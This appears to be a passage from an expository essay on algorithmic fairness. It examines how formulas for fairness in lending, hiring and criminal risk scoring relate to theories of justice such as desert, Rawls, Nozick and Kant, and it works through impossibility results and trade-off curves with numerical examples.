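- Errors run one way in each group. Members of the disadvantaged group may miss out on favourable decisions they deserve but never get undeserved ones. Members of the advantaged group may get undeserved ones but never miss out.
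- Some auxiliary variable helps to predict what people deserve but has no effect on the bias. In other words, among people who deserve the same decision and share the other features, it doesn't change the chance of an error.

An invented example shows why these assumptions help. Suppose 50% of applicants with strong files deserve an interview, and 20% of those with weak files. The employer refuses 40% of the deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group, and interviews 10% of the undeserving applicants in the advantaged group. The recorded interview rates are:

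| | Strong file | Weak file |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 30% | 12% |
| Advantaged group | 55% | 28% |

A statistician who sees only these four rates can work backwards:

1. In the disadvantaged group, bias removes the same fraction of deserved interviews from strong and weak files. The ratio 30/12 = 2.5 is therefore also the ratio between the deserved interview rates.
2. In the advantaged group, bias removes the same fraction of deserved refusals. The recorded refusal rates are 45% and 72%, so the ratio between the deserved refusal rates is 45/72 = 0.625.
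3. Only deserved interview rates of 50% and 20% fit both ratios.
4. Comparing these with the recorded rates reveals the 40% and 10% error rates.

With four equations and four unknowns, the solution is exact. Real data are noisier, so solving the equations directly can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Zhang and colleagues instead let the four unknowns vary smoothly with people's other features, and search for the values that make the recorded decisions most likely.

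Their measure of unfairness, θ, is the probability that the recorded decision differs from the deserved one. If the four types of applicant in the example are equally common, 14% of the disadvantaged group are wrongly refused and 6.5% of the advantaged group get interviews they don't deserve, so θ is about 10%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, so they knew which decisions were deserved. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With data on 2,000 people and all the method's assumptions met, their method scored 0.80 at predicting deserved decisions, while an ordinary model trained on recorded decisions scored 0.60. Their method scored 0.60 at predicting recorded decisions, while the ordinary model scored 0.77. They argue that their approach avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but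 an institution that checks its model against its own records would see a large loss of accuracy.

They also deliberately violated the assumption that errors run only one way, by giving each error it rules out a 10% chance. Their 95% confidence intervals for θ then contained the true value only 85% of the time with 2,000 people, and 84% with 4,000. More data doesn't fix this, because it narrows the intervals without removing the bias.

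### The résumé experiment

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to an experiment that the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004. The economists answered newspaper job ads with 4,870 fictitious résumés, each randomly given a Black-sounding or white-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points.

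The auxiliary variable is résumé quality. The economists had classed each résumé as high or low quality, and employers never saw this classification. Zhang and colleagues argue that the classification should therefore have no effect on the bias once the résumé's other features are fixed. But the economists made résumés high-quality by adding features such as experience, honours and skills, and the analysis already holds many of these fixed. Quality helps only if it predicts something about desert that the fixed features don't.

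The estimate of θ is 1.61%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85% to 2.36%. At that rate, about 78 of the 4,870 résumés got a decision they didn't deserve. The estimate is almost exactly half the callback gap because, under the assumptions, the gap equals the rate of wrongful refusals in one group plus the rate of undeserved callbacks in the other, and each group made up half the sample. In a balanced experiment like this one, θ therefore adds almost nothing to a simple comparison of callback rates.

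The method is more informative about where the unfairness came from. Almost all the estimates of preferential treatment for white-sounding names were close to zero, so the main problem was discrimination against Black-sounding names. If there was no preferential treatment, employers refused about a third of the deserving applicants with Black-sounding names. For a cluster of roughly 100 to 200 applicants, nearly all applying to be sales representatives, the estimated refusal rate was around 60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact leave more room for discrimination. But at the overall callback rate of 8%, a cluster of that size would have received only about 8 to 16 callbacks, so the 60% figure may be unreliable.

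Each method selected the same total number of applicants for callbacks. Of the applicants with Black-sounding names whom the new method selected, an ordinary model rejected 65%, a model with a fairness constraint rejected 51%, and a model that ignored the names rejected 34%. These differences could matter a great deal to applicants, but they don't prove that the new method chose better, because nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback.

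### Objections and replies

A coin flip satisfies the first assumption because it doesn't depend on group, but it doesn't give people what they deserve. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the assumption is necessary but not sufficient. The auxiliary variable rules out a pure coin flip, since résumé quality must help predict the deserved decision, but it doesn't rule out a lottery that gives good résumés slightly better odds.

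The method corrects for unequal treatment between groups but doesn't check whether the employer's standards are good. Suppose employers reject all applicants with gaps in their work history, including people who were ill. If they do this equally in both groups, the method will classify these applicants as deserving rejection. It assumes that the advantaged group never misses out on a deserved callback, so it can't detect an injustice that affects both groups equally. The "desert decision" is therefore closer to what the same employer would have decided without group bias than to what a philosopher means by desert.

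Relevant features can also reflect past injustice. If earlier employers refused to hire Black applicants, those applicants will have less experience, and a method that holds experience fixed will treat the difference as deserved. This would be a problem for real applicants, though not for the fictitious ones, whose histories the economists invented. In a similar example from Kuppler and colleagues' 2022 paper, a parole board might judge desert by reoffending and measure reoffending by re-arrests, but US police are more likely to arrest Black people who reoffend than white people who do.

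Zhang and colleagues offer a partial reply. Their method can let the deserved decision depend on group, by an amount the decision-maker sets in advance. An employer could specify, for example, that applicants from a disadvantaged group deserve a callback 5 percentage points more often than others with the same features. The employer can't determine from the data whether 5 is the right number, and so needs a moral argument for it. Zhang and colleagues also recommend varying the assumptions to see how much the results change. The résumé results changed little under mild or moderate departures from the assumptions, but severe departures could change them substantially.

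Citizens also disagree about what makes people deserving, so a state that enforces one desert base may be acting paternalistically. Kuppler and colleagues reply that some bases may be uncontroversial, and that a state may reasonably enforce others even if some citizens object. People may partly agree about desert in hiring. In the interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), participants at first tied fairness strongly to qualifications. But when they considered how to judge a whole list of qualified candidates, they moved towards fairness between groups.

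The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that desert can be the foundation of distributive justice. He argues that people can deserve unequal economic benefits only under institutions that are already justified, and that something other than desert must justify those institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a possible reply, that citizens deserve to live under such institutions because they need them to flourish. This reply makes need a desert base, so anyone who relies on it must give up the condition that people be responsible for what makes them deserving.

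## Checking what the formula leaves out of the theory

Most of the formulas so far compare groups, but most theories of distributive justice are about individuals. An egalitarian wants each person to have the same amount, which is a stronger requirement than the average woman having as much as the average man. A designer can easily miss this difference, because the formula looks much the same after replacing "individual" with "group" and "utility" with "expected utility".

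### What group averages hide

Suppose a bank's lending rule leaves four members of each group with these utilities:

| | Utilities | Average | Share with at least 4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Group B | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 50% | 0 |

The rule satisfies a constraint of equal expected utility, and both groups clear a threshold of 4. Under a group version of maximin, neither group is worse off than the other. But two people in group B have nothing, which matters to anyone who thinks these theories apply to individuals.

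Hertweck and colleagues think researchers have misdescribed what group metrics are for. On their account, a theory of justice describes an ideal distribution among individuals, and no real system reaches it. If the departures from the ideal fall more heavily on one group, that is a further injustice, which they call structural. They would therefore measure both how far individuals are from the ideal and how the departures are spread between groups, an approach they call "approximate justice".

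A system can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose all the students in a class deserve a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone from a small minority. Grades across the class hardly vary, so the class looks close to the ideal, and only a comparison between groups reveals the bias. A bank that decides loans by tossing a coin favours no group, but it treats equally deserving applicants very differently.

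For sufficiency, the proposal changes the formula. The earlier version required each group's average utility to reach the threshold. Suppose people need 10 units to survive:

- In the first group, 95 people have 10.1 units and 5 have none. The average is 9.6, so the group fails.
- In the second group, 95 people have 9.9 units and 5 have 20. The average is 10.4, so the group passes, although 95 people will die.

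Hertweck and colleagues compare the share of each group that has enough, which is 95% in the first group and 5% in the second.

Maximin needs a group test for a different reason. Suppose six equally talented people earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. In one version, members of groups A and B alternate up the pay scale. In the other, the three members of B have the three lowest wages. Maximin and leximin both rank the two versions equally, but someone who cares about structural injustice should prefer the first. Hertweck and colleagues suggest comparing each group's chance of being among the worst-off 5%, or how well the worst-off 5% of each group do.

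Their test for egalitarianism is less convincing. It compares the groups' average utilities, so the bank in the table passes. But if the ideal is 5 for everyone, only group B's utilities depart from it, and the test misses this because two people's gains cancel out two people's losses. Comparing the average size of the departures, which is 0 in group A and 5 in group B, would fit their own proposal better.

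The two tests can also favour different systems, and deciding between them is a moral choice. One option is to treat the group test as a constraint and choose, from the systems that pass it, the one closest to the ideal. Rawls orders his principles this way, putting fair equality of opportunity before the principle about the least advantaged.

Equal rates across groups don't guarantee equal chances for individuals. *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* (Castro and Loi, 2023) responds to a proposal that metrics such as equal error rates apply the philosopher John Broome's principle of fairness. It argues that Broome's principle requires equal chances for actual individuals, while the metrics secure only ratios within a population. If a bank approves 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay, each of those applicants did not necessarily have an 80% chance of approval. If the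 bank's model always gives the same answer for the same file, each applicant's chance was either 100% or zero.

### A proof that group fairness does not follow from justice

Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, build a proof on this kind of observation. Their example is a criminal trial, but the argument covers any yes-or-no procedure that makes mistakes. It has four premises:

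- A theory of justice picks out a feature, J, that justifies unequal outcomes. In a trial, J is whether the defendant is really innocent, even if nobody can prove it.
- Every other feature is morally arbitrary.
- A procedure is group-fair if people with the same J have the same chance of a good outcome, whatever morally arbitrary group they belong to. It is absolutely group-fair if this holds for every possible group, including groups of one person.
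- The procedure is deterministic, so some set of facts, X, settles the verdict. X may be very complicated, and may include the defendant's tone of voice or whether the judge is hungry. The court acquits if X = 1 and convicts if X = 0.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. If X = 1 for all the innocent defendants and for nobody else, the court is perfect. Every innocent defendant is sure of acquittal, so the court is also group-fair.
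2. Real courts make mistakes, so suppose X = 0 for some innocent defendants and X = 1 for others.
3. X is not the same feature as J, so people with X = 0 and people with X = 1 form morally arbitrary groups.
4. Innocent people in one group are sure of acquittal and innocent people in the other are sure of conviction. The court is therefore not absolutely group-fair.

If the court's only mistakes are acquittals of guilty people, the same reasoning applies among the guilty. A court could avoid this problem by convicting everyone or acquitting everyone. It could also toss a coin, since no earlier facts would then settle the verdict. But a coin gives guilty defendants the same chance of conviction as innocent ones, which defeats the purpose of a trial.

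Fairness between a few named groups is still possible, but it can leave convicted members of one group more likely to be innocent than those of another. In Cangiotti and Loi's example, 2,000 of 6,000 male defendants and 500 of 4,000 female defendants are guilty. The court convicts three-quarters of the guilty and a tenth of the innocent in each sex, so it is group-fair between men and women. Yet 400 of the 1,900 men it convicts are innocent (21%), compared with 350 of the 725 women (48%). (The paper misprints the total number of defendants as 12,000 and swaps two labels.)

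One could object that X isn't arbitrary, because a decent court's evidence tracks innocence fairly well. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex might also correlate with guilt, and that most people would still think it unfair to convict someone on that basis. Evidence does seem to differ from sex because it concerns what this defendant did, but that distinction doesn't come from J, which only requires that the innocent go free.

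Cangiotti and Loi would probably welcome this answer. They don't want to abandon group fairness, and they conclude that it needs its own account of which groups are morally arbitrary. A bank might be able to use a theory of desert to decide who deserves a loan, but not to justify comparing men with women instead of tall people with short people. A history of discrimination is a good reason to compare men with women, but that is an additional moral premise.

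### Error fairness

By contrast, Kuppler and colleagues (2022) give no group a special status. They call a prediction algorithm error-fair if its errors are statistically independent of every feature of the candidates, observed or unobserved. An algorithm that systematically underrated left-handed people would fail this test, although no discrimination law protects them. Public agencies often have a monopoly on what they distribute, so left-handed jobseekers couldn't turn to another provider.

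To measure error fairness, an auditor runs the algorithm on people whose records it didn't learn from and tries to predict the errors from those people's features. The measure is R², the share of the variation in errors that the features explain, and lower is better. Kuppler and colleagues admit that nobody can test for unobserved features, and they present error fairness as an aspiration. Reasoning like Cangiotti and Loi's suggests that it has to remain an aspiration. If the unobserved features include everything that determines whether a person repays, they also determine the error, so only an algorithm that makes the same error about everyone could pass.

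R² can also be low even when the bias is serious. Suppose a tenth of applicants are left-handed, and the bank's model underrates their chance of repaying by 10 percentage points compared with everyone else's. Individual outcomes are hard to predict, so the errors might have a standard deviation of about 40 points within each group. Handedness would then explain only about 0.6% of the variation in the errors. An auditor should also look at the average error for each group.

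Error fairness also covers only the prediction step. Kuppler and colleagues point out that choosing an indicator and measuring it can distort the differences between people too. The US system that predicted healthcare costs instead of medical need could have satisfied error fairness for costs and still have been wrong about need.

### Rawls as a test case

The maximin formula resembles only one part of Rawls's theory, the difference principle, which requires that social and economic inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls's first principle, which guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, takes priority over the rest of the theory. Fair equality of opportunity comes next, and the difference principle comes last. He meant the difference principle for the basic structure of society, which includes the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy,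 and not for small-scale decisions.

A bank that applies maximin to its applicants departs from this. Its worst-off applicants may be comfortable by national standards, since the poorest people rarely apply for mortgages. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) also points out that the usual reading of the difference principle as leximin is mistaken, because Rawls gave priority to the average or total benefit of a broader group, not to the single worst-off person. On this point, group formulas are closer to Rawls than individual ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, the principle is about reciprocity among people who contribute to the economy and is not adequate for the care of people with serious disabilities. A hospital may have good reasons to use maximin, but it can't simply cite the difference principle as one of them.

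A deeper problem is that maximin in every part of a society doesn't guarantee maximin in the whole. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, raised this problem for fair machine learning. A simple case has a bank and an employment agency, each with two possible rules, and assumes that the benefits add up:

| | Group A | Group B |
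|---|---|---|
| Bank, first rule | 6 | 1 |
| Bank, second rule | 2 | 2 |
| Agency, first rule | 1 | 6 |
| Agency, second rule | 2 | 2 |

If each institution follows maximin, both use their second rule, and each group gets a total of 4. Each group would get 7 if both institutions used their first rule, so applying maximin separately at each institution leaves both groups worse off.

This case depends on the two inequalities cancelling out, so it matters how often they do. Suppose people deal with ten institutions, and each can either give everyone 2 units or use a riskier rule that gives 1 unit to a third of people and 4 units to the rest. Applied to each institution separately, maximin selects the equal rule, and everyone ends up with 20 units. If all ten use the riskier rule and each person's results are independent across institutions, the average person gets 30 units and the worst-off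 tenth get about 22 on average. But if the same third of people get 1 unit every time, they end up with 10.

Local maximin is therefore a poor guide when disadvantages are spread across different people, and a much better one when they fall repeatedly on the same people. Automated decisions may well disadvantage the same people repeatedly, because institutions buy the same data and scores. A single bank can't tell from its own records which is happening. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response to Franke, suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income might do more to reduce inequality. Both would change the basic structure, where Rawls wanted the difference principle to apply.

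The best reply to the charge of misapplying Rawls is Gabriel's (2022) argument, in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, that AI systems are now part of society's basic structure. Gabriel gives two reasons. First, many separately acceptable transactions can add up to great inequality, so society needs institutions that correct for it, and AI systems now do part of that work in welfare, credit and insurance. Second, these systems profoundly affect people's life chances. Gabriel concludes that such a system should make the worst-off at least as well off as any alternative design would. Taxing the winners afterwards isn't enough, because a payment can't fully make up for a loss of social standing.

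Others extend the principle to companies. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues that a society can't realise Rawls's principles if only governments follow them. *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (Westerstrand, 2025) would give the providers of influential technologies some of the responsibilities of institutions in the basic structure.

These arguments make a good case that Rawls's principles are relevant to important AI systems. They don't solve the problem of adding up, because the bank and the agency in the table would get the same bad result even if both belonged to the basic structure. Under a more faithful formula, each institution would choose the rule that does most for society's least advantaged group, given what the other institutions do. A national tax and benefits agency could try to estimate this, but a bank would have to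 guess. Gabriel also limits the claim to major institutions and finds the case for applying the principles to other AI systems inconclusive.

### Nozick's entitlement theory

Rawls describes a distribution to aim for, but Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) denies that justice requires any particular distribution. In his view, people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received in a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, and past injustices should be rectified. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. If the fans were entitled to their money, Chamberlain is now entitled to it, however unequal the result.

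A fairness formula that takes only the final distribution as its input can't express this view, because two societies might have identical distributions, one produced by gifts and the other by theft. The "libertarian" test that Leben applied to the parole tool has the same limitation because it checks for a pattern by comparing outcomes with contributions.

A better attempt would be a historical rule, under which a holding is just if its owner acquired it justly in the first place or received it voluntarily from someone whose holding was just. With complete records, a computer could check this much as a lawyer traces the ownership of a house. Under this rule, unlike maximin, a series of just transfers always ends in a just distribution.

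Rectification is the difficult part, because no bank has records going back to the first acquisition of its customers' wealth, and nobody knows what people would own today if past thefts and frauds hadn't happened. Nozick tentatively suggested that a rough rule for rectification might be to maximise the position of the least well-off group. A libertarian who followed that suggestion could end up with a formula much like Rawls's.

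### Kantian duties

Kantians hold that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means, and must act only on principles that everyone could adopt. These duties concern our reasons for an action and how it treats people, so the outcome doesn't settle whether we have fulfilled them. Two lenders might make identical decisions, one after considering what applicants say about their situation and the other with no interest in hearing from them.

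The Prindle Institute (2026) uses a related idea from Rawls to question prediction itself. If treating people as free means treating them as sources of claims in their own right, an institution that governs by prediction without offering justification may be unfair even when its data are unbiased. The objection is strongest when a prediction replaces a person's own account, as when a court detains people for what others like them have done. It is weaker against a doctor who predicts side effects and then asks the patient what to do.

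Some duties can become constraints, such as bans on deceiving applicants or using their data without permission. Programmers can also write parts of Kant's test in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and check whether a principle would defeat itself if everyone followed it. But someone still has to describe the principle behind an action, and a slightly different description can change the result of the check.

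Consent is another thing the formula may leave out. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) suggests that if everyone agrees to the metric by which an algorithm will judge them, there is at least an initial case for accepting its decisions. A system can easily record that applicants ticked a box, but not whether they agreed freely, and jobseekers who depend on a single public agency have little choice.

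### Relational equality

Relational egalitarians care about whether people stand as equals, which is close to what the philosopher Nancy Fraser calls recognition, as opposed to redistribution. Suppose two employment agencies give the same training places to the same people. At the first, jobseekers can demand reasons for a decision and appeal it. At the second, a caseworker can take away anyone's place at will but happens not to. Jobseekers at the second agency depend on the caseworker's goodwill, even though both agencies make the same decisions.

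Attempts to formalise this view usually treat standing as something people can have more or less of. Rawls included the "social bases of self-respect" among the goods a just society distributes, and Gabriel uses this to bring social standing into the evaluation of AI systems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an account of fairness in machine learning that adds an equal right to justification to fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle.

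An auditor could then compare how often each group receives reasons, wins appeals or has to hand over personal information. On personal information, Gabriel cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who documented that marginalised groups face more data collection when they claim public benefits, and that agencies then use the data to scrutinise them further. These comparisons are useful, but they can't reveal power that nobody has used yet.

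### Procedural fairness

Procedural fairness concerns how an institution reaches a decision. Rawls distinguished three cases. Dividing a cake can be a perfect procedure if the person who cuts takes the last slice, because that produces the equal shares we already wanted. A trial is imperfect, since we know what the right result would be but can't guarantee it. A fair bet is pure procedural justice, in which the result is just only because the procedure was fair. This last case has no target distribution, and Cangiotti and Loi leave it out of their proof.

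Some procedures are easy to write as formulas. In a lottery for X places among n candidates, everyone's chance is X/n. Consistency requires the same decision for people with the same relevant features. Statisticians also use the term "conditional procedure accuracy" for how often a procedure is right about people with the same true label. Hinsch (2026) takes up the term in discussing procedural and distributive justice in statistical discrimination. Despite its name, it measures the procedure's results and not whether anyone got a hearing.

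Norman Daniels and James Sabin's "accountability for reasonableness" is a well-known procedural theory in healthcare. It requires public decisions, relevant reasons, opportunities to appeal and some way of enforcing these conditions. An auditor can check that an appeals office exists, but someone else has to judge whether its reasons are relevant. A good procedure can also produce a criterion that harms one group, and people may notice the harm only when they compare results. The philosopher Heinrichs argues that research on algorithmic fairness gives us reason to amend the theory. Metrics can give people grounds for an appeal, though they can't replace a fair procedure.

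### How much of each theory a formula can express

In the table below, "fully" means that a formula about individuals can state the whole distributive principle once someone supplies the utilities, weights and thresholds. Utilitarianism is the easiest case. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) defines it for a learning system as maximising expected utility within the population, and adds the common criticism that this ignores the distinctness of individuals. So a formula can state a theory completely even if many people reject that theory.

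| Theory | Expressible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Fully | The principle is a sum to maximise |
| Strict equality | Fully | It requires equal amounts for individuals, though group averages can hide inequality |
| Prioritarianism | Fully | It is a weighted sum, once someone chooses the weights |
| Sufficientarianism | Fully | It sets a threshold for each person, though it may not say whom to help when some must fall short |
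| Luck egalitarianism | Partly | Someone must separate choice from luck, and records rarely allow this |
| Equality of opportunity | Partly | A formula can compare prospects, but it can't settle which qualifications are valid or repair an unequal upbringing |
| Desert | Partly | A formula can compare what people get with what they deserve, but people dispute the desert base and often can't observe it |
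| Rawls's theory | Partly | Maximin is easy to write, but the theory governs institutions as a whole and puts liberties and opportunity first |
| Nozick's entitlement theory | Partly | A rule can check each transfer, but rectification depends on a history that nobody fully knows |
| Procedural fairness | Partly | Formulas can express lotteries and consistency, but not whether a hearing was genuine or a reason was good |
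| Kantian duties | Not as a distribution | They concern reasons and respect, although some can serve as constraints |
| Relational equality | Not as a distribution | It concerns power and standing, for which measurable goods are only a proxy |

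## Training to the objective and finding where objectives conflict

Developers can build a fairness formula into a system through its data, the training of its model, or the thresholds that turn the model's scores into decisions. Each option suits some theories of justice better than others, so the choice isn't purely technical.

### Three places to put the objective

Developers who change the data often reweight it, so that some past cases count for more than others during training. Suppose the bank's records match the earlier example, in which 60 of 100 people in group A repay and 30 of 100 in group B. Developers could give each repayer a weight of 0.75 in group A and 1.5 in group B, and each defaulter about 1.38 in group A and 0.79 in group B. The weighted repayment rate is then 45% in both groups, so group membership on its own no longer predicts repayment. Ferrara points out that developers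 can train any standard algorithm on such data, but that the changes may destroy useful patterns and often lack strong guarantees about accuracy.

This approach fits theories under which the records are flawed. A desert theorist who believes that past employers turned away deserving applicants has a reason to correct the data before training a model on them. But if the difference in repayment is real, reweighting tends to make the model overestimate group B's chances of repaying, and some people will get loans they can't repay.

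Developers can instead change the training objective, which is ordinarily to minimise prediction error. Zhang and colleagues write the fair version as minimising R(d) subject to C(d) = 0, where R(d) is the error of a decision rule d and C(d) measures its unfairness, for example by the gap in approval rates. Developers can also replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise R(d) + λ × |C(d)|, where λ sets how much extra error they will accept to remove one unit of unfairness. Maximin, priority and sufficiency fit this approach best, because developers can write people's utilities directly into the quantity they maximise or limit.

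Ferrara says this approach typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness but is tied to particular types of model. It can also have odd side effects. Suppose an employer's model must equalise hiring rates between men and women without using sex as an input. If the data include hair length, training may produce a model that favours long hair, which helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women.

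The remaining option is to adjust the thresholds without retraining the model, which works even on a system the bank has bought from someone else. Hardt and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for equalised odds. If a threshold of 0.5 would approve 70% of the repayers in group B and a threshold of 0.4 would approve 90%, the bank can approve about 80% of them by accepting everyone above 0.5 and tossing a coin for each applicant between 0.4 and 0.5.

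*Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) discusses the moral implications of this method's use of separate thresholds for each group and random decisions. Two people with the same score can get different answers because they belong to different groups, or by chance even if they belong to the same group and have identical files. Small, Sokol and colleagues likewise find in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that equalising rates between groups can conflict with treating similar individuals alike. Adjusting thresholds suits people who agree with Kuppler and colleagues that predictions should be accurate and that moral principles belong in the decision, but it doesn't fit formal equality of opportunity, which holds every applicant to the same standard.

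### Deriving the conflict

Wherever developers put the objective, some combinations of objectives are impossible. Write p for the share of a group that would repay, TPR for the approval rate among repayers and FPR for the approval rate among defaulters. The share of approved applicants who repay is then

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

In the example, TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.2 in both groups. The formula gives 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 86% for group A and 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63% for group B.

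The reason is easier to see with odds. Before the bank decides anything, the odds that a member of group A would repay are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In group B they are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Looking only at approved applicants multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR, which is 4 in both groups, so they rise to 6 in group A and about 1.7 in group B. Equal error rates multiply both groups' odds by the same factor, so odds that start out different stay different.

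The bank could instead require the same repayment rate among approved applicants in each group, say 80%. If it still approves 48 repayers in group A and 24 in group B, it can approve 12 of the 40 defaulters in group A (30%) but only 6 of the 70 in group B (9%), so the error rates are no longer equal.

There is an exception if the bank approves no defaulters, because every approved applicant in both groups then repays. But unless the bank also approves every repayer, which would require perfect prediction, repayers will make up a larger share of the people it refuses in group A than in group B.

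Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the same relationship to explain the COMPAS dispute. If base rates differ, a tool with equal predictive value across groups can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the tool had been equally good at catching reoffenders in both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, according to the equation. The actual ratio was nearly two, partly because the tool missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at the higher "high risk" cutoff preferred by some critics, who thought ProPublica had set it too low.

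The imbalance matters because courts use the ratings in sentencing. Suppose a low-risk rating leads to one year in prison and a high-risk rating to three, and the tool wrongly rates 40% of Black and 20% of white non-reoffenders high-risk. Chouldechova's formula multiplies the two-year difference in sentences by the 20-point difference in error rates. On average, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend 0.4 years longer in prison than white defendants who would not.

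### Scores and near misses

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar theorem about scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions, which for the bank would be:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who score 0.7, 70% would repay, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: repayers have the same average score in both groups.
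- Balance for the negative class: defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Calibrated scores must add up to the number of repayers, which is 60 in group A and 30 in group B. Suppose repayers average 0.8 in both groups. In group A they account for 48 of the 60 points, which leaves 12 points for 40 defaulters, an average of 0.30. In group B they account for 24 of the 30 points, which leaves 6 points for 70 defaulters, an average of 0.09. The defaulters' averages can match only if no points are left over, so that every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the bank can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that wouldn't help it choose borrowers.

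The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a loan officer who judges risk by hand. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids part of the conflict by requiring calibration of the scores but equal error rates of the yes-or-no decisions based on them. Both requirements can be met, but approved applicants in group B would still repay less often than those in group A.

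In practice, few people need gaps of exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the situation is close to one of the two exceptions. However, Bell and Bynum (2023) find in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models satisfy several "incompatible" metrics at once if a small margin of error is allowed, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which the trade-offs were often smaller in practice than the theorems imply.

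These findings are compatible, because how closely a model can meet all the criteria at once depends on the base rates. Suppose 51% of one group and 39% of another would repay. A model might approve 70% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in the first group, and 75% and 20% in the second. The shares of approved applicants who repay are then 74% and 71%, so the groups differ by no more than 5 points on any of the three measures. With base rates of 60% and 30%, the same approval rates give shares of 81% and 62%, and few people would call that 19-point gap a small margin of error.

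### Whether the conflict is a moral loss

Heidari and colleagues think the theorems are less troubling than they look. On the interpretation described earlier, equalised odds assumes that people are accountable for their true label, and predictive value parity assumes that they are accountable for the prediction made about them. Usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to demand both metrics. A bank that holds borrowers accountable for whether they repay would choose equalised odds, and needn't regret that approved borrowers in group B default more often.

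Loi (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, reaches a compatible conclusion by equating fairness with non-discrimination. Fairness may require calibration in one case and not in another, so a persuasive example for either metric doesn't show that fairness always requires it.

Some philosophers go further and deny that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Suppose half the people in group A each have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and the other half a 10% chance, while in group B the chances are 60% and 40%. The bank knows everyone's exact chance and lends to people above 50%. Both groups have a base rate of 50%, yet the bank approves 90% of the repayers in group A and only 60% of those in group B. The bank applies the same standard to everyone and makes the best possible use of the facts, and the gap arises only because repayment is harder to predict in group B.

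But creditworthy people in group B still lose out more often, and many people would call that a real loss even if nobody is to blame. Kleinberg and colleagues consider all three of their conditions natural ideas of fairness, and they conclude that outside the exceptions, any set of scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias." They also give a reason to care about calibration that doesn't depend on a rival theory of accountability. If the same score means different things in different groups, the decision-maker has an incentive to treat the groups differently. Loan officers who notice that approved applicants in group B default more often may start to distrust every applicant in the group, including those who would repay.

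So settling on one theory doesn't always remove the conflict. Someone who cares only about creditworthy applicants might want equalised odds to protect them from the model, and calibration to protect them from the loan officers. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, Erman, Furendal and Möller trace the conflict to two background conditions, imperfect prediction and unequal base rates. Both can change. Better data may improve predictions, and fairer wages may bring repayment rates closer together.

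Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, proposes changing the metrics instead. The new metrics would use matching, a statistical method that compares people from different groups who are otherwise alike. If the matched people are equally likely to repay, the equal-base-rates exception applies. But matching on income, for example, ignores any injustice that caused the difference in incomes.

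### Drawing and reading a trade-off curve

Fairness objectives can also conflict with the decision-maker's own goal. A trade-off curve shows how much of that goal the decision-maker gives up at each level of fairness. To draw one, developers set a limit on unfairness, find the rule that best achieves the goal within that limit, plot the result, and repeat with other limits.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 2, so that lending pays only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the model can only sort applicants into "strong" and "weak." The strong applicants are the people the bank approved in the earlier example: 56 in group A, of whom 48 repay, and 38 in group B, of whom 24 repay. If the gap in approval rates measures unfairness, these are the best rules:

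| Largest gap allowed | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56 | 0 | 32 |
| 37 points | 56 | 19 | 30 |
| 18 points | 56 | 38 | 28 |
| 9 points | 47 | 38 | 22.9 |
| 0 | 38 | 38 | 17.7 |

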